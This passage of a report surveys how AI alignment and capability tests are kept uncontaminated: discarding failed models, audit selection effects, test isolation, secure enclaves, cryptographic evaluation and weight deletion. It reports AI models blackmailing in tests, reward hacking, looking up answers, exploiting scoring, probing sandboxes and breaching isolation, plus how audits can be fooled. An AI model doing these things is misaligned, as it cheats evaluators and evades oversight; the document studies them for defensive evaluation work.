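| Average, if the developer never gives up | 50% | 18% | 10% |

In the last column, a developer who keeps going until a model passes does no better than one who trains against the test. Even if no idea works, one in ten misaligned models will pass, so the developer will eventually get a pass. MacDermott agreed that discarding helps only if some ideas work and others don't. He doubted that every idea would work, even if alignment were easy, so he thought testing would still be useful.

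The table also shows why the number of earlier failures matters. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that every failure on a good test should lower one's estimate of how many ideas work. An evaluator who reports a pass without mentioning two earlier failures may leave out the most important part of the result. Failures caused by the same mistake are also a reason to change the whole approach instead of trying the next idea.

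The reply also imagines an organisation willing to discard several training runs, at $10 billion each, before it gives up. At that price, MacDermott's 5.6 runs would cost about $56 billion. A developer who can afford only one run may have to use the model even if it fails, and then cares mainly about making the first attempt as good as possible. Testing part-way through training would reduce the waste. According to the reply, it would probably also work better than testing only at the end, because a weaker model is less able to fool the test.

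### When developers learn from a failure

After discarding a model, most developers would try to work out why it failed and change the training accordingly. MacDermott acknowledges that tests held back from training are normally used this way in machine learning, with earlier scores guiding the next attempt. He argues that this is still closer to trying ideas at random than to training on the test, and that overfitting is much less of a problem in practice.

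The effect depends on what the developer learns. Suppose the share of ideas that work stays at 10%, but the developer gradually discovers what the test looks for, so that misaligned models pass at a rate *r* instead of 10%. The aligned share of the models that pass is then

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9r)

This gives 50% at r = 0.1, 25% at r = 0.3 and 10% at r = 0.9. At r = 0.9, misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. The average number of runs per pass also falls, from 5.6 to 2.8 to 1.1, which would look like steady progress from the outside.

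But a developer may also learn how to make better models. If *b* is the share of ideas that produce an aligned model, the formula becomes

0.9b / (0.9b + (1 − b)r)

With r = 0.3, raising *b* from 10% to 25% brings the aligned share back to 50%. More generally, the reply to MacDermott argues that any change to training that weakens the test, including training on the test itself, can still be worthwhile if it improves the models enough. The reply also claims that learning which ideas are bad and dropping them is always better than drawing blindly from the same list.

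Some changes make things worse in both respects, and the reply gives the example of rewarding models for confessing few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with small faults would admit them and earn less reward, while a misaligned model could earn more by admitting nothing.

Anthropic's later attempts to reduce blackmail look like a redesign that raised *b*. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the assistant answers carefully. In the test, the model itself faces the dilemma and has to act. Training on the advice conversations reduced misconduct as much as training on test-like scenarios did, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of alignment. The team had compared many datasets by their results on the misconduct tests, which could have raised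 *r* as well, but the broader assessment suggests that a higher *r* doesn't fully explain the improvement.

Deleting a failed checkpoint and any earlier ones with the same fault stops the developer from patching the model, but staff who remember the result can still redesign it. To keep *r* low, an evaluator has to limit what the developer learns about the test, but that also makes it harder to raise *b*.

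### Going back to an earlier point in training

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a middle course between patching a model and starting again. The developer begins with a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. The developer then fine-tunes it to be helpful, honest and harmless, while auditing it for misalignment in several different ways. When an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the likely cause, goes back to a point before the problem arose, changes the training and tries again. This continues until the audits find no warning signs, or until repeated failures of the same kind force a change of plan. The developer also keeps monitoring the model after release.

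In a limited early example from the essay, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking on programming tasks, and adjusting the fine-tuning partly reduced it.

As in MacDermott's second strategy, the developer discards the weights that failed. But the new attempt starts from the same pretrained model, so any fault that arose in pretraining will still be there, and the attempts may fail together, as Matolcsi feared. If the developer doesn't go back far enough and the checkpoint already has the fault, training it to pass is just another patch.

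The developer also uses what the audits revealed, so *r* can rise with every round. Anthropic acknowledges that each round selects slightly for models that can get past the audits. According to the essay, excellent versions of all the proposed audits could plausibly withstand thousands of rounds, but with only two or three audits and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many. These are informed guesses. Each round may also waste much of an expensive fine-tuning run.

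A developer can look for the cause of a fault by running further tests on the failed model and comparing checkpoints from different stages of training. Deleting the model and checkpoints immediately would prevent the developer from patching the model, but might also destroy the evidence needed to avoid the same fault next time.

This approach depends on keeping the audits out of training, which is harder than it sounds. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (Redwood Research, 2026) discusses errors that Anthropic had disclosed. In about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the system that assigned rewards could see the model's chain of thought. Training may therefore have taught the model to write reasoning that looked good, which makes that reasoning a less reliable sign of misbehaviour. The same error affected two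 earlier models, one of which also had a separate, much smaller leak.

Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on reading the chain of thought, and doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward system receives. Such a check would almost certainly include a faulty sample if 8% were faulty, but it would have less than a 1% chance of including one from the smaller leak, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples.

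## How can a model be tested in isolation, and what does isolation fail to stop?

Discarding failed models works only if the test stays out of training, and the surest way to keep it out is to never let the developer read the questions. This is easy when the developer has published the weights, because the evaluator can download them and run the test on its own machine. If the weights are secret, the model and the questions still have to be on the same machine, and whoever controls that machine could copy either.

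The table compares five ordinary ways of arranging this.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | Who can read the questions | What the developer must trust | What the evaluator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on the evaluator's machine | Anyone | The evaluator | That the evaluator runs the model properly | Its own security |
| The developer's online service | The developer | Both | Very little | That the developer keeps no logs and runs the right model |
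| Weights handed to the evaluator | Both | The evaluator | That the evaluator does not leak or keep the weights | That these are the weights the public will get |
| Offline run by a competition host | The entrant and the host | The evaluator and the host | The host's security | The host's security, and that an entry cannot send the questions out |
| Escrow, where a third party receives and deletes both | The developer and the third party | The evaluator and the third party | That the third party guards and deletes the weights | That the third party guards and deletes the questions |

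### A promise not to keep the questions

Testing a secret model through its developer's online service is the simplest option because nobody has to move the weights, but the developer receives every test question.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUIGuard-Bench*, set out detailed conditions for doing this. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents that operate phones and computers by looking at the screen can recognise private information. It contains 241 recorded tasks, of which they keep 120 private because some show real personal information. A developer that wants a score on the private tasks gives them access to its model over the internet, and they run the test themselves. The developer has to agree to:

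- use the questions and answers only for this test;
- keep nothing except the temporary logs that the service needs to operate;
- refrain from training on the material, mining it for data or letting staff look at it.

If the developer can't give an adequate guarantee, the test should not go ahead. The developer receives only overall scores, not results for individual tasks. Wang and colleagues also want each test to record the model's version, the time, the number of retries and similar details.

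These records would help someone reconstruct how the test was run, but they can't show what happened to the screenshots on the developer's servers. The evaluator also can't be sure that the service ran the same model the public will get. As Angulo and colleagues point out, no independent evaluator can check what went into a closed model's training data, so evaluators often can't tell whether the questions leaked.

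The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, allows for this risk by keeping two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), says the "semi-private" tasks, used for interim scores, carry some risk of leakage because commercial online services have already received them. The foundation saves the fully private tasks, which the report calls "theoretically free from leakage", for final scoring.

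### Giving the evaluator the weights

If the developer gives the evaluator a copy of the weights, the questions never have to leave the evaluator, but the developer has to trust the evaluator with one of its most valuable files. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. This isn't a survey result, but the team includes people from Google, AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute, who would probably have heard of a case.

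Some evaluators receive a model's weights for work that is impossible without them, such as reading the model's internal activity or altering it to see how the behaviour changes. According to Trask and colleagues, these evaluators tend to have close ties to the developer, and some are its employees. Developers therefore sometimes share weights, but apparently not to protect someone else's test questions.

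### Offline competitions

Competition hosts avoid the problem by requiring entrants to hand over a working system. ARC Prize hosts its 2026 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, which runs the submitted systems without internet access. An entry therefore can't send the tasks back to its creator or call a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of 85% on the private tasks, within Kaggle's limits on computing.

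The 2025 contest also restricted what entrants could learn from their scores. The public standings during the contest were based on the semi-private tasks, but ARC Prize chose the winners by their scores on the private tasks at the end. Tuning a system to the standings would have helped little on the private tasks, unless it also made the system better in general.

ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their solutions as open source before they receive an official private score. This is the opposite of deleting the model after the test, and it lets anyone rerun the winning system and check it for tricks. It doesn't endanger the private tasks, because the published version is from before the system was run on them.

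These rules exclude any developer that wants to keep its model secret. ARC Prize therefore has a separate leaderboard that uses the semi-private tasks and lifts the limits on internet access and computing. As a result, systems built for the contest are tested on the best-protected questions, while the commercial models that most people use are tested on questions that may already have leaked.

### A third party that receives both

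A third party could hold both the model and the test, much as an escrow company holds money for a buyer and a seller who don't trust each other. The developer would send the escrow body a copy of the weights, and the evaluator would send it the questions. The escrow body would run the test on its own secure machines, report the score, delete the weights and questions, and prove to each side that it had done so. Kaggle already does a less secure version of this for competitions. An escrow body could start work before anyone has a reliable way to prove deletion, if it signed strict confidentiality agreements with both sides.

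Sending the weights is not the main technical difficulty. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer that in

(2 × 10¹² × 8) / 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes. Getting the model to run at the other end is harder, because large developers write their own software for their own machines. In the Google pilot, Trask and colleagues considered running Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with open-source components only, but judged this too large an engineering job. That model fitted on a single graphics chip. A larger one spread over many chips would presumably be harder still to move.

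The model could instead stay in the developer's data centre. An inspector, perhaps from an international body, would arrange the test there and be responsible for deleting the questions and logs afterwards. The developer would not have to send its weights anywhere, but the evaluator would have to trust that the inspector could find a hidden copy of the questions on the developer's premises.

Under either version, the developer and the evaluator no longer have to trust each other, but both have to trust the third party. A successful escrow body would also attract thieves, since its machines would at times hold several companies' weights. A secure enclave is meant to achieve the same result through hardware, with less reliance on any one organisation.

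### What an isolated model already knows

Isolating the test machine has no effect on what the model learned in training, which is how four of the five types of contamination described by Angulo and colleagues reach a model. Suppose a private medical benchmark asks which gene causes a patient's rare disease. A model could get the answer right without the medical reasoning that the question is there to measure, in any of these ways:

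1. **Direct.** The question itself was in the training data, perhaps reworded or translated.
2. **Derivative.** The training data included the published case report on which the evaluator based the question.
3. **Temporal.** The question asks the model to predict the gene from older evidence, but the model has trained on later papers that announced the discovery.
4. **Distributional.** The model has seen so many questions built in the same way that it recognises the pattern and skips the reasoning.
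5. **Acquired.** The model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

Keeping the questions secret prevents only direct contamination. Derivative contamination is especially hard to avoid in medicine, law and cybersecurity, where the evaluator usually needs public documents to establish the right answer. One remedy is to write questions that require the model to combine several sources. For temporal contamination, the evaluator can ask about things that nobody knew when the model's training data ended, as in the Einstein Test. With an ordinary commercial model, however, the evaluator has to rely on the developer's statement of when the data ended.

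Distributional contamination is easier for an evaluator to investigate alone. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing a set of changes before the test, such as new names, different numbers or an added irrelevant clause, and reporting the scores on the original and altered questions together. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 original questions correctly, but only 68% of 500 altered ones. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

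√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 500) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. The 12-point drop is more than four times that, so chance is a poor explanation. It would still be evidence and not proof, because the changes might have made the questions harder.

Alibaba's *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026) shows why an isolated test may need a separate check for memorised material. Its benchmark gives an agent a running application and asks it to build a copy without seeing the original code. The desktop and Android applications are open source, so a model could have trained on their code before anyone blocked its internet access. The Alibaba team compared four models' code with the originals, leaving out comments and standard phrases. On each platform, the typical copy reproduced less than 0.1% of the original's lines, and the highest figure was 3.2%. Large-scale copying from memory is therefore unlikely,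 but the comparison counted only identical lines, so it would miss a model that remembered how the original worked and rewrote it with different names.

### Answers that models find during a test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used an AI tool to search the logs of its past tests for acquired contamination. Hamin and Edelman reported the results in late 2025. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the model has to find a secret string, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the model had looked up the answer or a walkthrough online. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks discussed earlier, at least 0.1% of runs succeeded because the model had found a newer version of the software that already contained the repair.

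These averages combine models with very different rates. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases from GPT-5, one from o3 and none from nine other models. Both cases on SWE-bench Verified came from o3, which attempted 498 tasks, so its rate was 0.4%. Staff confirmed every successful case by hand, but the tool may have missed others. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and a more capable model might succeed more often. CAISI also found that models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded in doing so.

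Disconnecting the test machine from the internet doesn't stop a model from finding the answer in files left on the machine. CAISI found that agents had taken a Cybench solution from a configuration file that was accessible to them by mistake.

Isolation also doesn't stop a model from exploiting the scoring; that takes a better scoring rule. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a model has to attack a server through a specified security flaw, and an automatic check looks for the effect, such as the server becoming unresponsive. According to Hamin and Edelman, models passed in at least 4.8% of runs by overwhelming the server without using the flaw. Angulo and colleagues don't count this as contamination, because the model learned nothing about the answer.

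An evaluator that finds runs in which the model looked up the answer has to decide how to count them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding them if they are rare and marking them as failures if they are common. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 by itself and finds the answers to another five online. The uncorrected score is 55%. Discarding the five gives 50/95, or about 53%, and counting them as failures gives 50%. Without the lookups, the model would have scored between 50% and 55%, depending on how many of the five it could have solved alone. The evaluator could find out by repeating those five tasks offline.

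This kind of correction depends on having the transcripts, which is a reason not to delete everything as soon as the test is over.

### When the isolation fails

In the Alibaba benchmark *RECREATIONWORLD*, each agent works under a restricted user account. Before the run begins, the system checks from that account that the protected files are out of reach. If an isolation check fails, the benchmark voids the run rather than lowering the model's score. A zero would wrongly record the model as unable to do the task, while an ordinary score might include outside help. When it detects copying on its website tasks, the benchmark caps the score instead, so a model that simply repackages the original files can score at most 0.10 out of 1.

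An evaluator who voids a run because isolation failed should repeat the same task. If isolation fails mostly on long and difficult tasks, dropping those tasks would raise the average score. The evaluator should also publish the number of voided runs, because a model that causes the failures would otherwise get extra attempts without anyone knowing. In a safety test, a model's escape could matter more than its score.

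Agents often test these boundaries. *RECREATIONWORLD* counted operations in which four models tried to reach the outside network, open protected files, unpack the original application or gain extra privileges. GLM-5.3 had the highest rate in all four categories. GPT-6 Astra, which scored best on the benchmark, had the second-highest rate for network attempts but the lowest for protected files. The counts include failed and blocked attempts, and they don't establish that any agent got through or meant to cheat. They still show that telling a model to stay within the rules is not enough. Angulo and colleagues don't count such instructions as a safeguard, because a test that relied on them would depend on the tested system obeying.

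The technical barriers vary in strength too. The Alibaba team blocks network traffic on its desktop and web machines but has not yet confirmed an equivalent filter for Android. In principle, an Android agent could also recover the original application from the device.

Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 test that showed capable agents can breach the isolation around them. It was a single disclosed incident, and the developer had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, so it gives no estimate of how often this would happen. But it does mean that a transcript can't prove a model stayed isolated, even though it can show that the model searched the web, because a model that has broken out may be able to alter the record.

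To detect a breach of isolation, an evaluator needs monitoring that the model can't reach. Monitoring doesn't prevent a breach, but it shows which runs to void. Angulo and colleagues record the status of acquired contamination as "unknown" if the evaluator has not monitored the boundary, even if the evaluator has disconnected the network and reviewed the transcripts.

Few published scores come with this information. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers examine 38 documents that report test results. In 21 of them, the model could reach something beyond its own weights. Only one of the 21 clearly described any precaution, such as restricting the network or cleaning the test environment, though others mentioned precautions without enough detail. The readers often disagreed about whether acquired contamination was possible in a given test, so the figure is rough.

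### What an isolated model can no longer do

Cutting a model off from the internet removes legitimate help along with the answers. CAISI found that models in its tests most often used the internet to install software packages. In the hacking challenges, models also read documentation and consulted an online database of factorised numbers, as a human expert might. A model that fails offline because it lacks a software library could have succeeded in normal use. This matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where an evaluator could underestimate what an attacker with an ordinary internet connection could do.

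CAISI now runs its programming tests fully offline. In its cybersecurity tests, it lets models install packages and visit a list of approved sites, and it plans to monitor what else they try to reach in case the list is too narrow. It says that for some tasks, full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of what a model can do.

Scores are also hard to compare when evaluators give models different access. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading the others' published transcripts. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify whether to allow internet access.

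The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence lets AI models use their usual tools in its contest between them. Under the IOAI (2026) rules, each organisation runs its own model and submits up to 50 solutions per problem to Kaggle. It must declare whether the model used the internet, search tools, several agents, human-written prompts or other outside resources. The organisers release each set of tasks only when the matching student round begins, which leaves little time for answers to appear online. The contest can measure systems much as their developers use them, but it relies on the developers' declarations, and the tasks are no longer secret afterwards.

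An evaluator with enough time could run the same tasks offline and online. If a model scored 60% offline and 70% online, the transcripts would help show how much of the difference came from reading documentation and how much from finding the answers. The offline run should come first, because a model that types a secret question into a search engine has given it to an outsider.

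## How can a secure enclave hide the model and the questions from each other?

Trask and colleagues explain that secure enclaves help protect customers who rent computers from a cloud company. Without an enclave, the company could read the customer's data, or run a different program from the one requested and send back false results. With an enclave, the company could do either only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer or exploiting a flaw in the chip or the software.

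A model test puts two customers on one machine, one supplying the model and the other the questions. Each needs protection from the other as well as from the cloud company. Protecting them from each other takes further steps, which depend on the keys inside the chip.

### How the chip keeps and proves a secret

The key that encrypts an enclave's memory exists only while the enclave runs, and no software, including the cloud company's, can read the key. Anyone who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

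An outsider needs a way to check that the enclave is real and which program it is running, because memory encryption alone shows neither. The manufacturer therefore burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key and a matching public key. The chip signs statements about the enclave with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The manufacturer publishes certificates confirming which public keys belong to genuine chips. If a chip's secret numbers leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled the keys behind its certificates, a fake enclave could pass for a real one.

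### How to check the software from outside

Before each layer of software starts, the layer below it computes a *hash* of it, which is a short fingerprint of the code. Changing one character of the code produces a completely different hash. The firmware measures the operating system in this way, the operating system measures what it loads next, and so on up to the application. A common way to combine the hashes is to keep a running value *m* and update it at every layer:

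m ← H(m, next layer)

Here H is the hash function. If any layer differs from the expected one, the final value of *m* will differ too. The chip signs these measurements with its private key to produce the attestation report.

A hash is useful only if the evaluator knows which software it belongs to. Publishing the source code isn't enough, because building a program twice from the same code can produce slightly different files, for instance if the build process inserts the date. A *reproducible build* removes such differences, so anyone who starts from the public source gets the same file and hash. An evaluator without the skill to do this can rely on somebody else's rebuild. One honest person who publishes a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

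Before sending any questions, the evaluator checks three things:

- The signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate.
- The report contains a random number that the evaluator has just sent, which shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
- Every measurement matches the software that the evaluator expects.

The developer does the same before sending the weights. The report also contains a temporary public key that the enclave created when it started. Each side uses it to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave, so a dishonest operator can't show them a report from one machine and receive their files on another.

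A matching report doesn't guarantee that the software is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote login, which could let an administrator change the code after the evaluator has checked it. Enclave software therefore has to leave out such features and block or restrict outgoing messages. *Auditor in a box* makes the broader point that an enclave runs whatever code it receives, so it is useful only once the two sides have agreed on exactly what that code should do.

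### Approving code that neither side will show in full

Suppose two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could write a short program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each millionaire reads the program, uses the attestation report to check that the enclave is running it, and sends in their balance.

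This works because the program is not secret. But in a model test, the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for grading the answers may both contain trade secrets. Both sides want to keep their code private, but neither should approve the other's code if it might copy their files out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues propose a solution based on the fact that even secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. The secret is how the developer combines them. The developer can therefore black out the sensitive lines, while a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden lines use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The evaluator can then approve the code without reading all of it, and can black out parts of its own code subject to the same check.

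The result is the only remaining way for information to leave the enclave. Hidden code with no network access could still copy the questions into its output, which would reveal them to the developer if the developer received that output. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on who receives what.

### From launch to shutdown

OpenMined's PySyft software coordinates the test. With some detail left out, the procedure is:

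1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test, and one of them rents and starts the enclave. The only special power this gives the host is the ability to switch it off.
2. Both sides request attestation reports and check them.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can provide a mock version of its model or test, which the other uses to write compatible code.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator uploads the questions and any grading code.
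5. Each side reviews the other's code, including the check on the blacked-out lines, and approves or rejects it.
6. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever side they agreed on, or to both.
7. The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key.

The last step deletes the enclave's copy of the model, but the developer keeps the original. The evaluator keeps the questions and can reuse them on the next model.

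### The trial with Gemini

The 2026 trial of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite mostly followed this design. The model ran on one NVIDIA H100, a graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and an Intel processor encrypted the rest of the machine's memory. OpenMined reports that after AVERI's test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second one, using its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

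None of the partners published a score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that AVERI gave Google a confidential report containing qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Google's staff therefore learned something about how the model had done, and outsiders can't tell how much that revealed about the prompts. AVERI took no payment for the work, but it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

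The trial shows that two organisations can carry out the procedure with real secrets, but it can't show that the enclave made the score more accurate. No model had processed the AILuminate prompts before, so a first test over Google's ordinary online service should have been just as free of contamination. The benefit would come if AVERI reused the prompts on the next Gemini model and could still be confident that Google had never had them.

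How confident AVERI could be depends on three weaknesses that Trask and colleagues acknowledge:

- AVERI could not check all of Google's own code against the approved list.
- The operating system's source code is public and outsiders have validated the way Google builds it. But each build uses a private signing key, so nobody else can reproduce the exact file and confirm its hash.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

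Each of these requires AVERI to trust Google a little more. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company has little reason to conspire against its customers, but in this trial the cloud company was also the developer of the model being tested. The arrangement still protects well against prompts being logged by accident, but less well against a developer that sets out to cheat.

A smaller pilot in 2024 was more independent, because neither the developer nor the evaluator controlled the machine. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The enclave was on Microsoft's cloud, and services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. But the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset in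 place of the institute's confidential questions. The researcher could also see how the model was built, which a commercial developer would probably want to hide.

Preparing, approving and running that test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time working out and approving what the machine should do. Participants asked for something simpler, like the lock icon that browsers display when a connection is secure. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in 2026, but don't say how long these took. NIST has begun working with OpenMined on evaluations that use PySyft, which may show whether the process gets quicker with practice.

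### How far to trust the chip

Reproducible builds don't extend to the lowest layers of an enclave. The processor's microcode and the firmware of its security component are closed, so users have to trust Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues consider this risk limited because every customer of the chip gets the same low-level code, so a cloud operator can't use a special version to spy on one of them. The attestation report also includes the version number, so an evaluator can refuse an old version with known flaws.

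This doesn't help against a flaw that nobody has reported. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) points out that attestation confirms which software is running on which hardware, but can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors in either. Manufacturers have responded by publishing more of their code, including AMD's enclave firmware and Intel's enclave modules. Outsiders can check the published code for flaws, but they can't take a finished chip apart to confirm that it matches its design.

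Researchers have found such flaws repeatedly. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, cites attacks published in 2021, 2024 and 2025. Some infer secrets from side effects of the computation, while others interfere with the enclave or its memory. A successful attack could expose the weights or the questions, or undermine the evidence that the right program ran. Once a flaw is known, evaluators can recognise the affected software by its measurements and refuse to use it, but this doesn't protect questions that have already leaked. If a leak would be dangerous or very expensive, an evaluator might therefore limit how often it sends the questions to any machine outside its control.

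### Larger models and a look inside

According to the Gemini report, running in an enclave takes less than 5% extra computing. That figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements of the H100, not from the trial itself. Other measurements suggest that it is about right for large models. Rajore and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers behind TRUCE, timed Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, at 0.0530 seconds per question on an ordinary machine and 0.0535 seconds in an enclave, which is 1% longer. BERT, a much smaller and older model, took 18% longer in an enclave, but that added less than a thousandth of a second per question.

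Size is a bigger obstacle than speed, because the largest models need many graphics chips. *Attestable Audits* reported in 2025 that an enclave could not yet span more than one chip. A year later, an enclave could span several chips within one machine. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a test of GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips in an enclave provided by their company, Tinfoil. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to use clusters of many machines. Clusters bring a new risk, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a developer has built its model, even if the messages are encrypted.

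Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, designed the GLM-5.1 test so that an auditor can question the model, record and alter its internal activity while it works on an answer, and trace which parts of it handle which inputs. Someone with unlimited access of this kind could extract much of the developer's design, so the enclave controls and monitors what the auditor can take out. A 2026 conference paper, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, proposes a similar arrangement in which a standard interface gives the auditor useful signals but never the weights.

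The enclave slowed the model by 33 to 38% when the tools for recording internal activity were attached, compared with 5 to 7% in ordinary use. Most of the difference comes from the link between the main processor and the graphics chips, where data is encrypted in transit. Normally the graphics chips record a long sequence of operations once, then replay it for each token in response to a single instruction. The recording tools don't work during a replay, so the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions for each token, and the encrypted link delays every one.

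Even without the enclave's encryption, the slower mode made the model take 3.6 times as long in one of McCann-Sayles and Verma's comparisons. With the tools and the enclave together, the model took almost five times as long as in ordinary use with neither. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better-designed tools could avoid part of this slowdown by using the slower mode only for the layers under study.

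Trask and colleagues also suggest that enclaves could help when testing models with advanced hacking skills. They speculate that if a model tampered with its own weights or test environment, the measurements would stop matching and the enclave would halt at once. Measuring software only as it loads would not catch such tampering, because the software can change after the check, as it does in their remote-login example. Measurement would have to continue throughout the run, from a place the model can't reach.

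### Replacing the special chip with mathematics

Cryptography can also hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer on ordinary hardware, so neither side has to trust the maker of an enclave. TRUCE offers this option through EzPC, a system based on secure multi-party computation. It also offers an enclave and the simpler options of trusting the developer, the evaluator or a third party.

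In simplified form, each side splits its secret numbers into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, keeps one part and sends the other part to the other side. To hide the number 7, for example, it might keep 52 and send −45. Neither part alone reveals anything about the number. Each side's machine then calculates with the parts it holds. The machines can add without communicating, but they must exchange more random-looking numbers for harder operations. At the end, they combine their parts to reveal only the agreed result.

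A language model performs billions of these operations for each token, so the exchanges add up. Rajore and colleagues compared the options on Llama2-7B with a test of 5,153 questions. The times for the whole test are calculated from their time per question.

| Method | Time per question | Time for the whole test | Data transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.0530 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
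| Secure enclave | 0.0535 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| EzPC | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

EzPC's overhead is tractable, as Rajore and colleagues say, for a test like this one, whose questions ask only for the last word of a passage. But an answer of several hundred words would require the machines to repeat most of the work for every token, and current frontier models are far larger than Llama2-7B. EzPC also requires the developer to reveal the model's architecture, though not its weights. Its most efficient versions assume that both sides follow the protocol, though less efficient versions do not.

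A *zero-knowledge proof* addresses a different problem, which is how a developer can prove that a calculation was correct without revealing some of the numbers that went into it. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), the developer runs its own model on a test and publishes the results with a proof that they came from a model whose weights have a particular hash. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

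Producing a proof is very slow, though checking it is quick. For a toy language model with 250,000 weights, a proof took about 46 minutes (2,781 seconds) to produce and less than three seconds to check. The machine also needed a 219 GB file to produce it. Each token needs a separate proof, so an answer of 100 tokens would take about 77 hours of computing, although many machines could share the work. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model the size of Llama2-7B would need about two and a half years per token on the same equipment. This is only a rough estimate, because the time depends on the number of operations, which varies with the type of model. South and colleagues describe the system as extremely slow and not yet usable for frontier models.

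Even a fast proof would not keep the questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them to produce it. The method can hide the questions from the public, but the developer can still train on them. Its advantage is that the proof identifies the model, so a customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from weights with the same hash as the tested ones. An enclave could also record the hash of the weights during a test. But customers could check that the tested model is the one answering them only if the public service also ran in an attested enclave or could produce such proofs.

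## Should the tested weights be deleted, quarantined or returned?

Shutting down an enclave destroys one copy of a model. Other kinds of test leave copies on ordinary disks, and nearly every test leaves records. A rule to "delete the model afterwards" could mean deleting the evaluator's copy, the records, the developer's own checkpoint, or the backups and later models made from that checkpoint, and each deletion prevents something different.

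### What there is to dispose of

An evaluator or escrow body that received the weights has a copy that a thief could steal or its own staff could misuse. Deleting the copy ends both risks but does not protect the test questions.

Returning the copy achieves even less, because sending a file back creates another copy. The evaluator still has to delete its own, and the developer normally has the original. If the weights changed during the test, as they could in the Einstein Test, returning them might give the developer traces of the questions. Returning makes sense mainly for borrowed hardware, or for a version that only the evaluator has, such as one it fine-tuned while investigating a fault.

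The run state is usually in two places. The developer's servers may hold logs of the questions, and deleting these logs keeps the questions out of later training data. Deleting them does not help with questions that the developer received in another way. OpenAI, for example, funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The evaluator has the transcripts, which are the evidence for the score. If the evaluator stores them securely, deleting them adds little protection and destroys that evidence.

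Deleting the developer's checkpoint stops anyone from releasing, stealing or patching it, though the developer can usually train a similar model from an earlier checkpoint.

The last group is backups and derived models. A developer may have fine-tuned the checkpoint for several products, compressed it by storing each weight less precisely, or trained a second model on its answers. Backups and derived models all still work after the original is deleted, so an agreement to delete a failed model has to list them.

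### How to delete a file of weights

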